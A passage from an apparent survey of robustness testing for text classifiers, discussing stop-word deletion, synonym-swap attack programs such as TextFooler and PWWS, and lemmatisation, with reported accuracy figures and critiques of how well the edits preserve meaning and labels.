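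IBM's perturber library, which Tran describes, makes the exceptions in the last column. Its edit for dropping stop words keeps question, negation and logic words, and is meant to test how far a model relies on the other function words for sentence structure. With these exceptions, the film review and the question keep their labels, but "Shares are down" does not. "Up" and "down" are on NLTK's list, and they decide the label if the task is to sort financial news into good and bad. "Against" is on the list too, so "I am against the ban" becomes "ban", which is useless for a classifier that sorts opinions into for and against.

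Tran also used a language model to check whether edits kept the meaning. It classified 74% of the word-level edits as meaning-preserving, but those edits included typos, synonyms and split words as well as stop words, and the test used only six input texts. The figure is therefore very weak evidence about stop-word deletion in particular.

A large language model could instead decide from the context which words are safe to delete. Braga, Milanese and Pasi (2025), in *Investigating Large Language Models' Linguistic Abilities for Text Preprocessing*, tried this in six European languages and found that the models reproduced traditional stop-word removal with up to 97% accuracy. Agreement with a stop-word list is the wrong measure for label-preserving edits, because a model that sensibly kept "not" would score lower if the list contained it.

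### How programs insert them

Random insertion draws a word from the stop-word list and puts it at a random point between two words, or at the start or end of the text. It is easy to automate but needs at least as much care as deletion. If every word on Snowball's list is equally likely, about one insertion in eight adds a negation, which can turn "The film is good" into "The film is not good". Inserted question words can make a question's type ambiguous. Even a harmless word usually appears where nobody would write it, as in "The film of is good", and in named-entity recognition it may split a name.

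A second method avoids these problems by deleting stop words only from the training texts, then testing the trained classifier on complete texts. The test texts therefore contain stop words that were missing from training, all in their natural places. The gold labels are still correct because the test texts are unedited. However, the method tests an unusual model, since classifiers in real use have normally been trained on texts with stop words.

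### Lost information and unfamiliar text

Miyajiwala, Ladkat and colleagues (2022), in *On Sensitivity of Deep Learning Based Text Classification Algorithms*, used both deletion and this second kind of insertion to test BERT on four datasets. TREC-6 consists of the TREC questions sorted into six broad types, such as "human" and "location". SST-2 is the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The other two datasets are tweets sorted by sentiment and BBC news stories sorted by topic.

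Before deleting stop words, they expanded contractions, removed punctuation and single characters, and lowercased the texts. Once "can't" is expanded to "can not", the "not" can be deleted as a stop word. The table gives BERT's accuracy, in percent.

| Training text | Test text | TREC-6 | SST-2 | Tweets | BBC News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Raw | 96.9 | 90.9 | 68.1 | 98.2 |
| Raw | Tidied, with stop words | 93.0 | 90.0 | 67.1 | 95.0 |
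| Raw | Tidied, without stop words | 48.8 | 81.8 | 64.3 | 92.9 |
| Tidied, without stop words | Tidied, without stop words | 85.6 | 84.1 | 65.0 | 97.7 |
| Tidied, without stop words | Raw | 55.2 | 86.8 | 65.4 | 98.0 |

On TREC-6, deleting stop words from the test questions cut accuracy from about 97% to 48.8%. The deletion shrank the cleaned test set from 3,123 words to 1,493, which left the classifier only about three words per question.

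A drop like this can happen because the deleted words carried information the model needed, or because the shortened questions looked too different from the ones it was trained on. Training a second model on questions without stop words removes the mismatch but does not restore the information, and that model scored 85.6%. Matching the training and test text therefore removed about 37 points of the 48-point drop and left about 11. About four of the 37 probably come from the tidying, which alone lowered the first model's score from 97.2% to 93.0%.

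The share of questions that lost their label could be much higher than 11%, because a model trained without question words can still guess some labels correctly. For example, it can learn that "governor" usually appears in questions about people. It may then be right about "first governor Alaska" even though those words don't show whether the writer asked who, when or where. Miyajiwala and colleagues did not have people label the shortened questions to check how many were still answerable as labelled.

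The 37 points are equally hard to interpret. Some of the errors may be on questions that people could still classify, such as "many people live Chile", even without "How". Those errors would show a real weakness in the model. Other errors may be on questions that lost the only word that indicated their type, such as "who" or "when", and a model that relied on those words had learned the task properly. Separating the two kinds of error would require finding the shortened questions that people can still label, then testing the original model on those alone.

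Accuracy fell much less on the other datasets. On the film reviews in SST-2, it dropped from 90.9% to 81.8%, and training without stop words recovered only about two of those nine points. Most of this loss therefore seems to come from missing information, whereas retraining recovered most of the loss on TREC-6. The missing information probably includes negations, although these were not deleted separately in the experiment.

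On BBC News, accuracy fell from 98.2% to 92.9%, and more than half of that drop came from the tidying. A model trained and tested without stop words scored 97.7%, the same as one trained and tested on tidied text that still had them. The deletion removed about 40% of the words from both the news stories and the film reviews, so the amount of text lost does not explain the different results. News topics depend mainly on names and subject words, and a long story has plenty of them.

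Dickinson found something similar in US Supreme Court opinions with a simpler classifier, which counts words and short phrases. Its two tasks were to predict whether a decision was liberal or conservative and whether it rested on constitutional law. Deleting the words on any of three standard stop-word lists from both the training and test texts lowered F1 in all twelve comparisons, but by no more than 0.017, and none of the drops was statistically significant. Deletion still removes some distinctions, such as the one between the US Constitution's Privileges *and* Immunities Clause and its Privileges *or* Immunities Clause, whose names differ only in their conjunctions.

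### What happened when stop words were added

The last row of the table gives the results for insertion. BERT was trained on text without stop words and tested on text with them. On three datasets, accuracy stayed about the same or rose. The largest gain was on SST-2, from 84.1% to 86.8%, perhaps because the test reviews had their negations restored. BERT had also been pretrained on ordinary English, so it had already seen stop words.

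TREC-6 was the exception, with accuracy falling from 85.6% to 55.2% even though the restored stop words made the questions easier for a person to classify. The model had learned to classify fragments of about three words and did badly on complete questions. Lost information can't explain the drop, because the full questions contain everything the short ones did. Capitals and punctuation were restored along with the stop words, and they caused some of the drop. A model trained on cleaned questions that kept their stop words lost almost ten points when tested on raw ones.

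Miyajiwala and colleagues also tested an LSTM and a convolutional network (CNN), another older type of neural network. They describe the CNN as quite robust to deletion, but its accuracy on TREC-6 fell from 86.4% to 46.4%, while the LSTM's fell only from 86.0% to 69.2%. The effect of insertion depended on whether the restored words were in the model's vocabulary. The LSTM's accuracy on BBC News fell only from 95.3% to 92.7% when they were, but from 96.8% to 72.9% when they were not and all reached the model as the same "unknown" marker.

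### Deleting content words instead

If stop words carry little information, deleting nouns, verbs and adjectives should affect a classifier more than deleting stop words does. In *Evaluating Text Classification Robustness to Part-of-Speech Adversarial Examples*, Samadi and Sullivan (2024) tested a CNN on reviews. They first deleted ten random words at a time from film reviews, which changed the outcome in 12,873 of 99,000 trials. At least one deleted word was a noun in 81.7% of those cases, and they conclude that the classifier was especially sensitive to nouns.

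That percentage needs to be compared with the one for unsuccessful trials, because if one word in five is a noun, ten random words will include at least one noun 89% of the time, whether nouns matter or not. There is clearer evidence of harm from their tests on Yelp business reviews, where deleting the most damaging 10% of nouns, verbs and adjectives that their program could find cut accuracy from 92% to 18%. But a review that loses "terrible" may no longer be negative, and they did not check whether the labels still applied.

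The most detailed recent evidence comes from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, who tested eight large language models. The task was natural language inference, the same three-way comparison of sentences (follows, contradicts or neither) that Zhao and colleagues used for typos. They used MNLI, a standard dataset, and ANLI, whose writers deliberately tried to fool language models. Their program deleted whole classes of words from both sentences, so it did not follow any stop-word list. (*Brittlebench* does include ordinary stop-word deletion among its edits.)

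They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived:

R = 100 × (accuracy on edited text − c) / (accuracy on original text − c),

where c is the accuracy of guessing, here one third. A model that falls from 90% to 60% has an R of 47.

Where they had the models' answer scores, they also corrected for any preference for one answer. Editing the text can make this preference much stronger. With all nouns deleted, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the MNLI items, up from 52%. Its R was 22 before the correction and 49 after, so much of its apparent loss was a shift towards one answer. The table gives the range of corrected values across models.

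| Words deleted | R on MNLI | R on ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | 98–99 | 94–100 |
| Pronouns | 94–99 | 92–99 |
| Determiners, such as "the" | 91–93 | 91–95 |
| Adverbs | 73–77 | 82–84 |
| Verbs | 64–79 | 49–64 |
| Nouns | 47–70 | 14–29 |
| All except nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | 68–77 | 24–42 |
| All except nouns and verbs | 30–38 | 8–25 |

(The rows for conjunctions and adverbs, and the one that keeps four classes, cover four open-weight models. The others add GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.)

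Deleting a single class of function words hurt these models' performance only a little, while deleting nouns hurt it a lot. Deleting adverbs did more harm than deleting determiners or pronouns, probably in part because part-of-speech taggers usually label "not" and "never" as adverbs.

Deleting nearly all function words at once was much more damaging. On ANLI, models given only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs kept 24% to 42% of their advantage over guessing, not far above the result for deleting every noun. Part of this drop came from numbers, which the program also deleted. Deleting numbers alone lowered R on ANLI to between 65 and 71. Still, the results for single classes are a poor guide to the effect of deleting a whole stop-word list. A model may classify a text correctly without "the" because "of" and "who" still show how the sentence fits together.

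Some function words can also let a model guess the label without comparing the two sentences. MNLI's writers, for example, often used "not", "no" or "never" when they needed a contradiction. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested this on 368 new items that none of the models could have seen. A negation word appeared in 39% of the contradictions written in MNLI's style, and in none of those in a second set written to avoid such clues.

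With only nouns and verbs left, seven of the eight models kept 42% to 59% of their advantage over guessing on the MNLI-style items and 62% to 74% on the others. With only the nouns deleted, all eight did better on the MNLI-style items, which still had their negations. So when deleting "not" lowers a model's accuracy, the model may have lost part of the sentence's meaning or a clue that let it guess the label without using the meaning.

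## Replacing words with WordNet synonyms

Deleting a noun or verb often removes the evidence for a text's label. Replacing it with a synonym should keep that evidence. But synonyms are rarely interchangeable in every sentence, so a program needs a way to find one that fits the sentence it is editing. Several of the best-known programs do this badly, and researchers disagree about how many of the resulting tests are fair.

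### How WordNet groups words

WordNet is a database of English that researchers at Princeton University began building in the 1980s. It groups nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into synsets, which are sets of words that share one sense. Each synset has a short definition. A word with several senses belongs to several synsets.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, give the example of "recommend". One of its synsets, defined as "express a good opinion of", contains "recommend" and "commend". Another, defined as "push for something", contains "recommend", "urge" and "advocate". "Commend" and "urge" are therefore both synonyms of "recommend" but not of each other. A program that ignores word senses treats "commend", "urge" and "advocate" all as candidate replacements, but only "commend" suits the film review "I highly recommend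 it".

### The steps of a swap

The table follows a careful program through a similar sentence, "The critics highly recommended it".

| Step | What the program does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tag the part of speech | Decides whether each word is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | "recommended" is a verb |
| Choose the sense | Compares the sentence with the definitions in WordNet | "express a good opinion of" |
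| List candidates | Takes the other words in that synset | "commend" |
| Match the inflection | Puts the candidate into the same form as the original | "commended" |
| Replace | Puts the new word in the old one's place | "The critics highly commended it" |

Choosing the right sense of a word is the hardest step. If the program takes "recommended" in "The critics highly recommended it" to mean "push for something", it may produce "The critics highly urged it", which is unnatural and no longer clear praise. The simplest method is to take the first sense WordNet lists, which is usually the most common one. NLTK's built-in method picks the sense whose definition shares the most words with the sentence. Since definitions are only a few words long, a single word shared by chance can determine which sense it picks.

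PWWS, a 2019 program that searches for harmful WordNet swaps, doesn't choose among a word's senses. Chiang and Lee give the example of a news story about a company in Kentucky, in which PWWS changed the headline "Company Wins Grant to Study Peptides" to "Company profits yield to bailiwick Peptides". It replaced "Grant", which here means a sum of money, with "yield", a synonym for the verb "grant" in the sense of "concede". It also replaced the verb "Study" with "bailiwick", a synonym for the noun "study" in the sense of a field of knowledge. In the story's text, "A company" became "amp company" because WordNet also lists "A" as an abbreviation for ampere.

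Checking the part of speech would have prevented "yield" and "bailiwick", but not two of PWWS's other swaps. PWWS changed "world" to "cosmos" in "around the world", and "blood" to "lineage" in a sentence about a scientist analysing a politician's blood. All four words are nouns, so the program would have had to choose the right sense.

Testers also limit which words a program may replace. In *Perturbed examples reveal invariances shared by language models*, Rawal and Toneva (2023) skip stop words, words of fewer than four letters and words the program has already changed. These rules prevent the replacement that produces "amp company" but not the one that produces "lineage".

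### Right sense, wrong word

A synonym with the right sense can still be a bad replacement if it belongs to a different register, meaning the level of formality or the period that a word suggests. "Wherefore" means "why", but Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, point out that swapping them could change the correct label if the task is to tell modern English from Early Modern English. It is unusual for an edit to preserve the meaning but change the correct label. The same problem could affect a classifier that sorts texts by formality, since "commend" is more formal than "recommend".

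Synonyms also differ in strength, as "great" and "superb" do, and this can matter even when a task has only two labels. One review that Morris and colleagues examined calls a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable". When a search program changed "hardly" to "just", BERT's prediction changed from negative to positive. Both words can mean "barely", but "just memorable" is less clearly a criticism, and a person might be unsure which label is right.

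The words in a fixed phrase have a meaning together that they lack separately. If a program changes "precious stone" to "valued rock", each new word is close to the old one, but the phrase no longer means a gem. In one example from Rawal and Toneva, their program turned "A man laughs out loud" into "A man laughs out loudly", which is odd but harmless. In their other example, "slayer" replaces "killer" in "This game is a killer, totally blew my mind". They treat this as a swap that a filter for offensive language should ignore. But "a slayer" isn't slang for something excellent, as "a killer" is, so a filter that reacts to the change isn't clearly wrong.

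Technical terms often have no true synonyms, only related terms. In one news story printed by Chiang and Lee, a search program changed "arthritis" to "bursitis" and "painkillers" to "sedatives". Arthritis affects the joints, while bursitis affects the small sacs of fluid that cushion them. The story's topic label is probably still correct, but a classifier that sorts medical texts by disease should assign it a different label.

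### How TextFooler searches for swaps

TextFooler, the best-known tool that searches for synonym swaps, made the "bursitis" edit. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presents it as a way to change a classifier's prediction while keeping the text similar in meaning. It needs only the model's predictions and their probabilities.

TextFooler first ranks the words of a text by importance. It deletes one word at a time and measures how far the probability of the correct label falls:

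I(w) = p(y | x) − p(y | x without w),

where y is the gold label and x is the text. If the deletion changes the prediction, the program adds the increase in the probability of the new label, so that such words rank higher. It then drops stop words from the ranking and starts with the most important word that remains.

TextFooler next finds replacements using word embeddings instead of WordNet. Embeddings represent words as lists of numbers, arranged so that related words lie close together. Ordinary embeddings often put antonyms such as "good" and "bad" close together too, because they appear in similar sentences. TextFooler therefore uses embeddings that other researchers had adjusted to move synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart. It takes up to 50 of the word's nearest neighbours that meet a minimum similarity. Jin and colleagues give this minimum as 0.7, on a scale where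 1 is the maximum, but Morris and colleagues report it as 0.5.

The program then keeps only the candidates with the same part of speech as the original word and puts each into the sentence. A separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, turns the original and edited sentences into embeddings, and the program rejects the candidate if the two are too dissimilar.

Finally, TextFooler tries the remaining candidates on the classifier. If any change the prediction, it keeps the one with the highest sentence similarity and stops. If none does, it keeps the candidate that most lowers the probability of the correct label and moves on to the next word.

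The search is very effective. The table shows BERT's accuracy on 1,000 texts from each of four datasets.

| Dataset | Before the search | After the search | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% |
| Long film reviews | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| Yelp business reviews | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% |
| AG News (news sorted by topic) | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% |

The short reviews average 20 words, so TextFooler changed about three words in each and consulted the classifier 166 times to choose them.

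Jin and colleagues also ran a version that picked the words to replace at random. BERT's accuracy fell only to 68.3% on the short reviews and to 80.8% on AG News. The program still tested replacements on the classifier and kept the most harmful, so choosing the synonyms at random too would probably lower accuracy less.

### Why a search finds bad synonyms

A program that keeps only the swaps that change a prediction tends to keep invalid ones. Suppose that 20% of candidate swaps are invalid, and that an invalid swap changes the prediction 30% of the time but a valid one only 2% of the time. Out of 1,000 random swaps, 60 of the 200 invalid ones and 16 of the 800 valid ones would change the prediction. The program would keep these 76 swaps, of which only 21% are valid, compared with 80% of the original 1,000.

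With a better model, an even smaller share of the swaps the search keeps would be valid. If valid swaps changed the model's prediction only 0.5% of the time, the search would keep 4 valid swaps and 60 invalid ones. The share of valid swaps in a search's output is therefore a poor guide to the share among random swaps from the same list.

In *Double Perturbation*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) used a program that chose a pair of listed synonyms, such as "film" and "movie", for each film review. It then searched for a slightly different review in which swapping that pair changed the model's prediction. For example, it replaced "grease" with "musicals" in the phrase "a bad high school production of grease". Replacing "bad" with "unhealthy" in the edited review then changed the prediction.

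They then asked people to label the sentiment of 100 such cases, before and after the swap, and took the median of three answers. The sentiment stayed the same in 85% of cases when the program made the swap in the original review, but in only 71% when it made the same swap in the review that the search had found. The search had apparently found sentences in which the same words were worse synonyms.

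With 100 cases, each rate is uncertain by seven to nine percentage points either way, and some changes may come from raters who would have labelled the same review differently on a second reading. The program picked the pair of words whose individual scores from the model differed most, so the 85% does not describe random swaps.

Searches also tend to choose rare words. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) counted how often the original and replacement words appeared in the classifier's training texts. On AG News, the words that TextFooler removed had appeared a median of 736 times, and the words it inserted a median of 18 times. For PWWS on Yelp reviews, the medians were 5,715 and 13. Rare words are more likely to be archaic, technical or out of place, though they can still be good synonyms.

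Unfamiliar vocabulary seems to explain many of the changed predictions. Hauser and colleagues trained BERT on extra copies of its training texts, with some important words replaced by nearby words in the embedding space. TextFooler's success rate then fell from 90.5% to 29.8% on Yelp and from 85.0% to 52.4% on AG News. BERT's accuracy on unedited Yelp reviews hardly changed.

They also found that TextFooler's sentence filter compares each new version of a text with the previous version rather than the original. A text can therefore move far from its original meaning through small changes that each pass the filter. Comparing every version with the original cut the attack's success rate to 25.0% on AG News and 49.2% on Yelp, without any change to the classifier.

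Rawal and Toneva instead search for the WordNet swap that changes a model's output least, to test whether the same edits also have little effect on a second model. Their method avoids the preference for harmful swaps, but it is biased towards swaps that happen to have little effect on the first model.

### How much of the problem comes from ignoring senses

Chiang and Lee checked 26,600 words that PWWS had replaced in 4,140 news stories. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms for the word as the story used it, while 75.4% were synonyms for a different sense of the word. Another 3.8% were different forms of the same word, such as a noun in place of a verb.

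Another of their results suggests that this problem comes mostly from the candidate lists rather than the search. They took the words that TextFooler had replaced and listed the 30 nearest neighbours of each. On average, a list held 0.22 synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 in a wrong one. So only about 18% of the synonyms had the right sense before any search chose among them, which is close to the rate for PWWS. The comparison is rough because the two programs draw on different lists. Still, someone who makes random WordNet swaps without choosing a sense should expect many of the same errors.

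The lists also show that neighbours in an embedding space are often not synonyms. About 27 of the 30 neighbours were not synonyms, antonyms or forms of the original word. The neighbours of "team" included "squad", but also "appliance", "chore" and "computers".

These counts may overstate the number of bad swaps. Chiang and Lee used NLTK to choose each word's sense, and a wrong choice could make a good swap count as a bad one. WordNet also divides senses very finely, so a synonym from a neighbouring sense sometimes fits well. But they concede that even a synonym in the right sense may not fit the words around it. No one read the 26,600 swaps to see how far these errors cancel out.

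### The dispute over meaning

Jin and colleagues asked two university-educated native English speakers to judge TextFooler's edits to 100 film reviews and 100 sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset for natural language inference. The judges first labelled a shuffled mix of original and edited texts. Their labels for the two versions matched for 92% of the reviews and 85% of the sentence pairs. They then rated each edited text as similar to its original (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The average score was 0.91 for the reviews and 0.86 for the sentence pairs.

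The lower figure for sentence pairs makes sense because a small change to a noun can decide whether one sentence follows from another. If a kid in a red hat is running, it follows that "a kid is running" but not that "a girl is running". Jin and colleagues list this swap of "kid" to "girl" among TextFooler's errors, along with a change from "shows" to "testify" that produced "testify the ransom money".

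Three years later, *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) still cited their results as evidence that synonym edits usually preserve the meaning and label, although it acknowledged that a subtle word change can alter the meaning.

Morris and colleagues also tested TextFooler and got a much less favourable result. They took 100 successful edits from each of three sets of reviews and showed each to ten online workers, with the original beside it and the differences highlighted. The workers rated their agreement with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 to 5. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28, closer to "not sure" than to "agree". Edits from an older program that searches with a genetic algorithm averaged 2.70.

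They attribute much of the disagreement to the question raters were asked. Two long texts that differ in three words are similar by almost any standard, even if those words reverse the meaning. In one film review, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A rater could reasonably call the two reviews similar, since they share most of their words, but could hardly agree that the changes preserve the meaning.

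This explanation is plausible, but the two studies also differ in their raters, in the classifiers TextFooler attacked and in whether the raters saw the changes highlighted, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the wording.

Hauser and colleagues had similar trouble with their raters. In a first trial, many online workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning of a sentence, perhaps because both words fit the same context. The researchers added a note explaining that fitting the context was not enough, and rejected workers who gave strange answers to test questions like this one.

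Workers then rated single swaps made by four search programs on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). For each program, they rated 100 word pairs alone and another 100 within an 11-word passage.

| Program | Source of candidates | Words alone | In context | Rated above 5 in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Neighbours in an embedding space | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
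| PWWS | WordNet | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT's guesses for the position | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | BERT's guesses, with a stricter sentence filter | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

PWWS did about as well as TextFooler when raters saw only the words, but much worse when they saw them in context, as would happen if PWWS chose synonyms for the wrong sense of a word. For example, "lineage" is an acceptable synonym for "blood" on its own, but not in a sentence about a blood test.

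The two programs that use BERT's predictions did worst, because a word can fit a sentence and still mean the opposite of the original. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which BAE changed "a bad high school production" to "a great high school production", and the classifier correctly switched its label to positive.

Hauser and colleagues conclude that between 96% and 99% of successful edits by these programs do not preserve the meaning. No one rated whole texts to get this figure. They calculated it from the ratings of single swaps:

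P(valid) = Σ p(i) × qⁱ,

where p(i) is the share of edited texts with i swaps and q is the share of single swaps that raters accepted. An edited text counts as valid only if every swap in it is. With q = 0.24, as for TextFooler, a text with one swap has a 24% chance of being valid, a text with two has about 6%, and a text with three has little more than 1%.

The formula assumes that the swaps in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues think this makes their estimate of the share of texts with only valid swaps too high, because people are less likely to accept several changes at once than each of them separately. But the estimate could also be too low if valid swaps tend to occur together in some texts and invalid ones in others. In the extreme case, where 24% of texts had only valid swaps and the rest had only invalid ones, the share would be 24% however many swaps each text contained.

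A larger difference between the two sides is that they often measured different things. Jin and colleagues found that most edits kept the label, and their critics found that many edits changed the meaning. Both can be true, because an edit can change the meaning of a text without changing its label. "Around the cosmos" is a bad replacement for "around the world", but the story is still world news. For a test that compares predictions with gold labels, how often the label survives matters more. The best direct figures for TextFooler are still the 92% and 85% from its own designers, but they come from two judges and 200 texts and cover neither news topics nor long reviews.

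Swaps that change a text's correct label can also seriously distort a classifier's measured error rate. If TextFooler makes a classifier wrong on nearly every text and 8% to 15% of the correct labels have changed, most of the errors are real. But a classifier that resisted nearly all valid swaps would still appear to fail on the texts whose labels had changed.

Morris and colleagues tested how often the search succeeds with good synonyms. They raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and added a grammar checker. Ratings for preserved meaning rose to about 4 out of 5. TextFooler's success rate against BERT on the three sets of reviews fell from 85–93% to 5–14%.

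They take this as evidence that BERT is fairly robust to synonym swaps that preserve meaning and grammar. But the filters may also have removed many fair tests, since Hauser and colleagues found that raters accepted some swaps well below these limits. Many of the edits that passed the filters only changed a word's form, such as "films" for "film", rather than replacing it with a synonym.

### Automated grading

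Bad synonym swaps are still a problem in recent work on large language models. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen 2.5-72B, an open-weight model from 2024, to grade short answers to school science questions. The model received the question, a reference answer and the grading rules, and chose a label for the student's answer. It agreed with the human graders' label 76% of the time with two labels, correct and incorrect, and 57% of the time with five.

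They then edited the students' answers in several ways, including swapping in synonyms, adding typos and extra words, and introducing errors like those of text-scanning software. Synonym swaps reduced the model's performance more than any other edit. Paraphrasing had almost no effect or slightly improved the results.

The two failures printed in the paper suggest that replacing words with synonyms changed the meaning of the answers, rather than that synonyms confuse the model more than typos do. In the first, the question was what happens when a student closes a switch in a circuit, and the correct answer "The motor will go on" had become "The alarm will go off". The model was right to mark the new answer as incorrect.

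In the second, a student explained that topaz is harder than the other minerals because none of the materials could scratch it. After the edit, the answer contained the phrase "none others them same materials". A human grader might also have rejected the edited answer, but the model's output wrongly stated that the student had written about quartz, a word not in the edited answer.

Deng and colleagues made their edits with nlpaug, a software library that can take replacement words from WordNet, word embeddings or a language model's predictions, and they don't specify which they used. Replacing "motor" with "alarm" looks more like a prediction of what might "go off" than a dictionary synonym, since no ordinary thesaurus lists the two words as synonyms. The good results with paraphrases also suggest that new wording is not the main difficulty, although a paraphrase may make a clumsy answer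 clearer and so easier to grade.

### Biomedical documents

A specialist vocabulary can avoid some of these errors. Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*, tested a classifier that labels medical articles by study type, such as randomised trial or case-control study. They took synonyms from the UMLS, a collection of medical vocabularies that groups terms by concept, much as WordNet groups words by sense. Before each swap, they used a program called MetaMap to select the sense of the term by identifying the concept behind it.

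They also restricted the edits to terms that should not affect the label. The program could replace the names of drugs, diseases, genes, places, parts of the body and bodily processes, but not descriptions of a study's methods. In one sentence about case-control studies, "colorectal cancer" became "large intestine cancer".

A second kind of edit replaced a term with a different concept of the same type. In the same sentence, "colorectal cancer" became an advanced cancer of the bladder. The edit changes the disease, but the sentence still describes case-control studies, so the label is still correct.

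Ming and colleagues replaced 30%, 50% or 100% of the eligible terms in 33,205 test articles. The classifier's F1 fell further as the share rose, and replacing concepts lowered it more than substituting synonyms. They also compared the original classifier with three versions trained to rely less on an article's subject. When synonyms replaced 30% of the terms, all four lost similar amounts of F1, but at 100% the original classifier lost the most.

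Their harshest test replaced every eligible term with a different concept and also deleted, inserted or swapped random words. The original classifier's F1 fell from 0.668 to 0.573, and it lost 25% of the labels it had previously assigned correctly. A version trained with medical terms hidden in half of the articles started with the same F1, which fell only to 0.601, and it lost 21% of its correct labels.

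The test used no synonyms, so these figures don't measure sensitivity to them. The random deletions also make it less certain that the labels are still correct. For example, deleting "randomized" from a short description of a trial may remove the only word that shows what kind of study it was.

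## Lemmatisation and other changes of word form

A program can also edit a text by changing only the forms of its words. Lemmatisation replaces each word with its lemma, or dictionary form, so that "ran" becomes "run" and "cars" becomes "car". This avoids most of the wrong-sense swaps that synonym programs make, because the replacement is a form of the same word. But it also removes information such as tense or number, and some labels depend on that information.

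### Lemmatising and stemming

Stemming has a similar aim but cuts off word endings by rule, without a dictionary. The best-known stemmer for English, which Martin Porter published in 1980, applies its rules in five phases. Stanford NLP's *Stemming and lemmatization*, a textbook chapter, describes a rule that removes "-ement" only if the rest of the word is long enough. The rule turns "replacement" into "replac" but leaves "cement" unchanged.

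Stemmers usually remove more than lemmatisers. A lemmatiser removes inflectional endings, such as the plural "-s" and the past "-ed", which mark different forms of one word. A stemmer also removes derivational endings, which turn one word into another. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) lists "-ly", "-ful" and "-tion" as examples. Porter's stemmer reduces "operating", "operational" and "operative" to "oper", even though "operating" in "operating system" and "operative" in "operative dentistry" have very different meanings.

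Stemming also produces strings such as "replac" and "oper", which are effectively misspellings for a model trained on ordinary text. If a classifier fails on stemmed text, the tester can't easily tell whether the lost grammar or the unfamiliar strings caused the failure.

### Why a lemmatiser needs the part of speech

The table shows the lemmas for the sentence "The women saw that dinner was cooking". The last column gives the output of NLTK's WordNet lemmatiser when the program doesn't supply parts of speech and the lemmatiser treats every word as a noun.

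| Word | Part of speech | Correct lemma | Treated as a noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | Determiner | the | The |
| women | Noun | woman | woman |
| saw | Verb | see | saw |
| that | Conjunction | that | that |
| dinner | Noun | dinner | dinner |
| was | Verb | be | wa |
| cooking | Verb | cook | cooking |

With the right part-of-speech tags, the result is "the woman see that dinner be cook". Without them, the lemmatiser gets all three verbs wrong. It leaves "saw" unchanged because a saw is also a tool. It turns "was" into "wa" by removing the "s" as if the word were a plural, an output that Raymond (2010) posted to an NLTK forum in *The wordnet lemmatizer problem*. A programming book from Packt shows that the lemmatiser leaves "cooking" unchanged by default but returns "cook" when the word is tagged as a verb.

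A tester who forgets the tags therefore runs quite a different test, because many of the verbs keep their tense and lemmatisation introduces a few misspellings.

Even knowing a word's part of speech is sometimes not enough to determine its lemma. *Lemmatization and Normalization*, from the documentation for the Python library Wn, gives the example of the noun "leaves", which can be the plural of "leaf" or of "leave". Braga and colleagues note that "leave" is the correct lemma in a text about staff absences. They asked five open-weight language models to lemmatise texts, and the models agreed with spaCy, a standard language-processing library, on 77% to 83% of English words. In five other European languages, agreement was only 51% to 70%. The models were right in some of the disagreements, as in one printed example where a model correctly separated the two meanings of "leaves".

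### What the edit removes

Testers expect lemmatisation to preserve labels because it keeps the content words in their original order. The lemmatised sentence above is still about women, dinner and cooking, but it no longer shows whether there was one woman or several, or when they saw the dinner. It also doesn't show whether the dinner was ready, because "dinner was cooked" becomes "dinner be cook" too.

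The table gives an invented example for each kind of information that lemmatisation removes, with a label that could depend on it.

| Removed | Original | Lemmatised | Label at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | "The patient smoked" | "the patient smoke" | Former or current smoker |
| Number | "The scan shows lesions" | "the scan show lesion" | One lesion or several |
| Comparison | "The old phone was better" | "the old phone be good" | Opinion of the new phone |
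| Agreement | "The sheep were ill" | "the sheep be ill" | One animal or several |

Lemmatisation turns both "The patient smoked" and "The patient smokes" into "the patient smoke". A reader would probably take this for a present tense with a missing "s" and conclude that the patient currently smokes. The edit is therefore invalid if the task is to record smoking status, but the label is still correct if the task is to sort medical notes by topic.

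Often another word in the text gives the same information as the removed ending. "The patient used to smoke" becomes "the patient use to smoke", which still describes a former smoker, and "two lesion" still means more than one. Lemmatisation can change the correct label only when the ending is the only evidence for it. A program can find some of these cases by looking for test texts that have different gold labels but become identical after lemmatisation. The edit must be invalid for at least one text in each such pair.

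Language models encode the information that lemmatisation removes. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) trained small classifiers to identify a word's grammatical form from BERT's activations. Averaged over BERT's layers, the classifiers were right for 99% of plural nouns, 97% of past-tense verbs and 91% of comparatives. Lemmatising a text therefore changes the information available to BERT, though these results don't show that BERT uses tense or number to choose a label.

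### Preprocessing is a different experiment

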